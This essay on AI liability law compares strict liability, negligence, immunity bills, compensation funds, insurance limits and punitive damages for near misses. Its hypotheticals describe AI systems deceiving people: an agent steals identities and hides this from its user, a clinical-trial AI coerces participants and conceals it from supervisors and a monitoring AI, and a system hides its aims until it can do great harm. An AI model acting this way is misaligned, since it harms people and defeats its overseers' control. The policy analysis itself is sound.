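Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue a phone company over a swindler's calls, although a power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. Ball fears that if AI developers had to pay for every misuse, they would be paying for a large share of all human wrongdoing. The comparison works well for a model that drafts a fraudulent email. It is less convincing for a model that explains how to make a weapon, because a phone company does not supply the content of its customers' calls.

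Many developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would end the immunity of every company it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all of those companies to liability at once.

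Ball's proposal also leaves out the compensation fund, even though Ball cites estimates that the vaccine programme delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury cases. Without a fund, people harmed by a customer's misuse would receive nothing under the plan if the customer had disappeared or had no money.

### Negligence or strict liability

Weil argues that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Suppose a new feature would earn its developer $50 million. If the expected harm to outsiders were $20 million, the developer could pay for it and still profit. If it were $80 million, strict liability would make the project unprofitable, which Weil thinks is the right result.

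Weil's second argument is that strict liability gives developers more reason to invest in safety research than negligence does. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under negligence, a developer can usually protect itself by following established practice, so it gains little from discovering something better. Under strict liability, any discovery that prevents harm saves it money. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that this matters most for people who never use the product, because they can't switch to another company as a dissatisfied customer can.

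The same essay gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims might be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable for conduct by the agent that would be unlawful for a human, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended it or could have foreseen it.

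Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits that developers do not capture. Suppose the feature with $80 million of expected harm would also bring $60 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, raising its total benefit to $110 million. The feature would be worth having, but strict liability would still stop it. Weil answers that the government should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than let developers leave their costs to the injured.

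Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough to keep liability from making models overly cautious. For example, most people who ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine have good reasons, but a few may want to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay for every resulting injury would have an incentive to make the model refuse too often. A general grant for AI research would not change that incentive. The government would need to reward particular kinds of answers, and nobody has a workable way of doing so. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if its decision to let the model answer was unreasonable.

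Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can fail when a company is too small to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it may as well take the more profitable option. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company had been careful if it chose the safer release, which gives it some reason to do so.

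Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's view that courts will look only at whether a developer took the usual precautions, arguing that releasing a product can itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company may be liable for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury find a developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness if its model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide.

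Strict liability seems most attractive for abilities that offer the public little and could do enormous harm, such as designing a new pathogen. For everyday medical or legal advice, Ramakrishnan's worry about excessive caution carries more weight. A legislature could try to apply strict liability only to the most dangerous abilities, but the line would be hard to draw. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Both sides would leave the developer open to lawsuits, so neither supports a vaccine-style shield.

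### Two bills with similar thresholds

Two bills written in 2026 take opposite approaches to almost the same disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. According to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026), these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model bill by Tsalidis for the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable for 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

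Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to kill 150 people. The developer had published its safety plans but had carelessly, though not recklessly, left a weakness in the model's safeguards. Under the Illinois bill, the victims' families could not recover damages from the developer. Under ordinary negligence law, they might win if they could prove the carelessness and its connection to the attack. Under the model bill, they would need to prove only that the AI model had caused the deaths.

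A developer could qualify for the Illinois shield by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. That is much less than the FDA demands of a vaccine maker, and less than the yearly outside audit in Ball's plan. OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

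The model bill would make every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful system liable. Any one of them could have to pay the full amount and then seek a share from the others. A developer that published a model for download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Hospitals, shops and other businesses that only use a model would not be liable.

Neither bill provides a compensation fund. The Illinois bill would protect developers without giving anything to the people who lost their claims. The model bill would give victims a strong claim, but it does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims who won a large award might collect only what the developer could pay. Under either bill, victims of smaller accidents, such as one that killed 20 people, would still have to rely on ordinary law.

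The Illinois bill has stalled. The Illinois General Assembly lists its last action as a return to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. That month the legislature instead passed the audit law, which contains no shield like the one OpenAI had supported. According to McDermott, the law also gives private individuals no right to sue for violations.

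## Whether a capped fund could cover harms too large to pay for

The vaccine fund pays for injuries that occur one at a time. An AI disaster could produce thousands of claims in a day. Some disasters would be uninsurable, meaning that no company or insurer could pay the damages or that no court would survive to award them.

### What makes a risk uninsurable

On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil described three situations in which a harm would be too large to pay for. First, if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. Second, a disaster might be so disruptive that the courts stopped working. Third, if humanity died out, there would be nobody to sue or compensate. A fund can help only in the first situation, because it needs working institutions and living claimants.

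In the same 2024 interview, Weil put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, found in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the largest single policies are in the low billions and that companies holding several have no more than $20 billion of cover in total. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so $20 billion corresponds to roughly 2,000 deaths. The capital behind all American property and liability insurance is about $1.1 trillion.

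AI developers probably have much less cover than that. Trout expects their existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. In October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also warned in its filing that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

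Some developers could pay more than an insurer would. Trout points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt them, though a $1 trillion judgment might.

### How far the money would go

Suppose Congress set up an AI fund with $4 billion, a little less than the vaccine fund holds, and the fund paid $250,000 for each death, as the VICP does. It would be empty after 16,000 deaths. If a million people died, it could pay only $4,000 for each death.

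Even a levy raised to match the expected cost of a catastrophe could leave the fund far short. If AI had a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $2 billion a year, which the large developers could afford between them. But a fund that collected $2 billion a year would need 500 years to save $1 trillion, leaving interest aside. There is nearly a one in ten chance that the catastrophe would happen within the first 50 years, when the fund would hold at most $100 billion. If it happened at the end of the first year, the fund would have $2 billion, enough to cover 0.2% of the damage.

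Insurers usually cover losses too large for one policyholder to pay by combining many unrelated risks, so that premiums from policyholders who had no large losses that year pay the claims of those who did. An AI fund would cover a handful of companies building similar systems, which could cause losses at the same time. A backer with far more money would have to pay what the fund could not.

### When the government has stood behind an industry

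The US government took on liability for a vaccine in 1976, ten years before it created the VICP. Officials feared a swine flu pandemic and planned to vaccinate the whole country, but insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who refused to supply the vaccine without insurance. Congress therefore made the federal government the defendant in any injury claim, with a right to recover what it paid from a manufacturer that had been negligent.

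About 45 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme that December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out less than $100 million. Insurers had withdrawn because they could not predict the loss, which turned out to be small. The episode shows that a government promise can keep a product available, but it provides little evidence of how a government would cope with a trillion-dollar claim.

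Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because a reactor accident could cause more damage than any insurer would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits nuclear operators' liability and divides the cost of an accident into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If an accident caused $20 billion of damage, the government would have to find about $6.5 billion. The law commits Congress to decide after the accident what more the victims need, but does not set money aside in advance.

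The industry layer is the most useful part for AI. Reactor operators pay most of their share only after an accident, so they don't need centuries to save up the money. But there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, and a disaster at one developer could wreck the finances of the others. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure might set off a stock market crash, and the developers' contributions would then fall due when they could least afford them.

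Government support can also make companies less careful. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress then agreed to share the largest losses. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a modest profit.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can rely on them to prevent accidents even if the operator's liability is limited. No regulator can yet make the most capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers, or their private insurers, to bear the risk of catastrophe.

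An example with figures from Ramakrishnan shows how little of the risk of a very large disaster AI developers bear now. A developer with $5 billion in assets could spend an extra $40 million to cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which would reduce expected harm by $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, and it would be cheaper to take the risk.

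In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues for accepting a legal limit on liability, since a developer can't pay more than its assets anyway. If the law set the limit well above those assets and required insurance up to it, the developer would face a larger bill than it does now. For a company with $5 billion in assets, a $20 billion limit would quadruple the money available to victims. Trout also expects insurers to act as private regulators, as they have in the nuclear industry, where they send specialist engineers to inspect plants. But Trout later estimated that a company can insure itself for at most $20 billion, so private insurance would cover no more than a tenth of a $200 billion disaster.

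### Fees that reflect the risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure larger risks and charge developers for it. Anyone who trained a model above a certain size would have to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would promise to cover damages that private insurance could not.

Unlike the flat vaccine tax, the fee would depend on the risk. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $40 million precaution reduces the expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. If the fee equaled the expected harm, taking the precaution would also cut the fee by $1 billion, so the developer would choose to take it. This incentive works even though the developer could never pay for the disaster, because the developer pays the fee in advance.

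Setting the fee is difficult because developers know most about the danger and have an incentive to understate it. Trout proposes surveying a large group of experts each year, mostly independent ones but including the developers, and using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how the others will answer. Those whose estimates turn out to be more common than the group predicted are paid the most. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if enough of the others do too. To remove the remaining conflict of interest, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

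Part of the revenue would go to safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. Under the standard matching formula, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no matching money, while one that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total.

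The fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover depended only on a plant's maximum power. Trout criticises these fees because they gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it. The AI plan could have the same fault, since Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If the surveyed experts judged only the danger of a model of a given size, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same. To avoid this, the experts would also have to judge each company's safeguards, which they could do only if the companies disclosed them.

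Trout acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay compensation for human extinction. The fee would act only as a tax on that risk, without insuring anyone against it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would also charge developers for the risk of catastrophe, but only after a near miss, when courts would award punitive damages. A near miss here is an accident small enough to compensate but that happened in a way that shows it could have been a catastrophe.

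Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system monitoring it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill. The company was lucky in a sense, because a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have waited until it could do far more damage.

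Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would add this sum as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million.

Those damages would be too low if most such risks never produced a near miss. If only one in ten did, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would face a 10% chance of paying $2 billion. Its expected cost would be $200 million, although the expected harm from the risk it created was $2 billion. To deter it fully, the award would have to be $20 billion. That is the most any company can insure, and a smaller developer might be unable to pay it.

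Weil's own formula can give either figure. It appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one claimant, and N is the expected harm from the catastrophes that nobody could pay for, here $2 billion. CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation. CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk and equals 1 if all the injuries are equally connected to it.

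If there was a 10% chance of an accident that did $10 million of harm, the harm expected in advance was $1 million. Each claimant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives $200 million and the total is $20 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done. Using that figure, $10 million, brings the total back to $2 billion, a tenth of what the developer should pay. The formula therefore deters fully only if the jury estimates how likely the accident was before it happened.

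To estimate the fraction EP ÷ EA, the jury would ask how much the precautions that protect this claimant would reduce the catastrophic risk. Suppose that halving the danger of deceptive recruitment would also halve the risk of catastrophe, while halving the danger of dosage errors would reduce that risk by only 10%. For the same loss, a participant whom the system deceived would then receive five times the punitive damages of one harmed by a dosage error.

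Even a one in a million chance of extinction would produce an award of $80 billion, because at $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Few developers could pay that, either as damages or as one of Trout's fees. Weil probably would not see this as a flaw, since he told AXRP that a company facing such odds should wait until it has better safety tools.

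### Whether courts could make this work

Current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be unprovable in most AI cases. But Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite a punitive award if it argued in its defense that it could not have reduced the risk of its model behaving dangerously, since it released the model anyway. State courts or legislatures could also stop requiring malice or recklessness.

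The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because no legislature can waive it. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down an award of 145 times the compensation and indicated that few ratios of ten or more would be acceptable. Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. One is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of Weil's imagined catastrophe would not be parties.

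Even if the courts allowed such awards, juries would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests that experts test how likely a model is to be capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to cause one if it could. The jury would then decide what a reasonable developer should have believed before the accident. Trout predicts erratic results and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

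Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to Trout, whose fees also depend on expert guesses. Weil adds that juries need only be right on average, but that would be enough only if developers could pay any award, and they can't. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, which is also the most the developer can pay. If one jury awards $10 billion and another $30 billion, the average award is correct, but the developer pays $10 billion in one case and $20 billion in the other, an average of $15 billion. Unpredictable juries would therefore deter too little.

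The most serious weakness of punitive damages is that some catastrophes may come without a near miss. If an AI system concealed its aims until it could do great damage, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages would not work for such risks. Trout's fee has the advantage here because developers would pay it whether or not anything had gone wrong.

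Developers could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a company might keep its model out of clinical trials but do nothing about the model's tendency to deceive people. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this problem and answers that juries should give the most weight to injuries closely connected to the catastrophic risk. This would weaken the incentive to prevent only the unrelated accidents. The weighting would not help if the company prevented every accident that could lead to a lawsuit, since there would be no award to adjust.

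Compulsory insurance would fill part of the gap. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital instead. The insurer would charge for the risk immediately, and it might be more cautious than an overconfident founder. But an insurer has no reason to charge for damage above its policy limit. And if the law required more cover than the market offers, it would in effect ban the model.

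### Using both

A fund and punitive damages could work together, since a fund is better at paying victims and punitive damages are better at deterring developers. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. Several US states already take a share of punitive awards. Diverting part of the money would also make the awards easier to defend, because it is hard to explain why someone who lost $100,000 should receive $20 million for a catastrophe that never happened.

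If the fund charged fees like Trout's, a court would have to avoid charging for the same risk twice. Suppose a developer had paid $2 billion for a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. After a near miss, the company's own tests turn out to have indicated a 1% risk, for which the fee should have been $10 billion. The court could award the missing $8 billion as punitive damages and charge honest developers nothing more. The damages would discourage companies from understating their risks, and the fees would cover catastrophes that come without warning.

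Victims should not have to win a lawsuit before the fund pays them. Ramakrishnan sees a case for government compensation for AI injuries, especially if AI causes mass unemployment, but thinks making people prove a claim against a developer first would be wasteful. Ramakrishnan also doubts that compensation should be limited to injuries from AI.

The combination would fail if the fund copied the vaccine programme's limits on lawsuits. If the victims of the clinical trial had to accept $100,000 each from a similar fund, the developer would avoid the $2 billion charge, and a court might never examine how close the system had come to causing a catastrophe.
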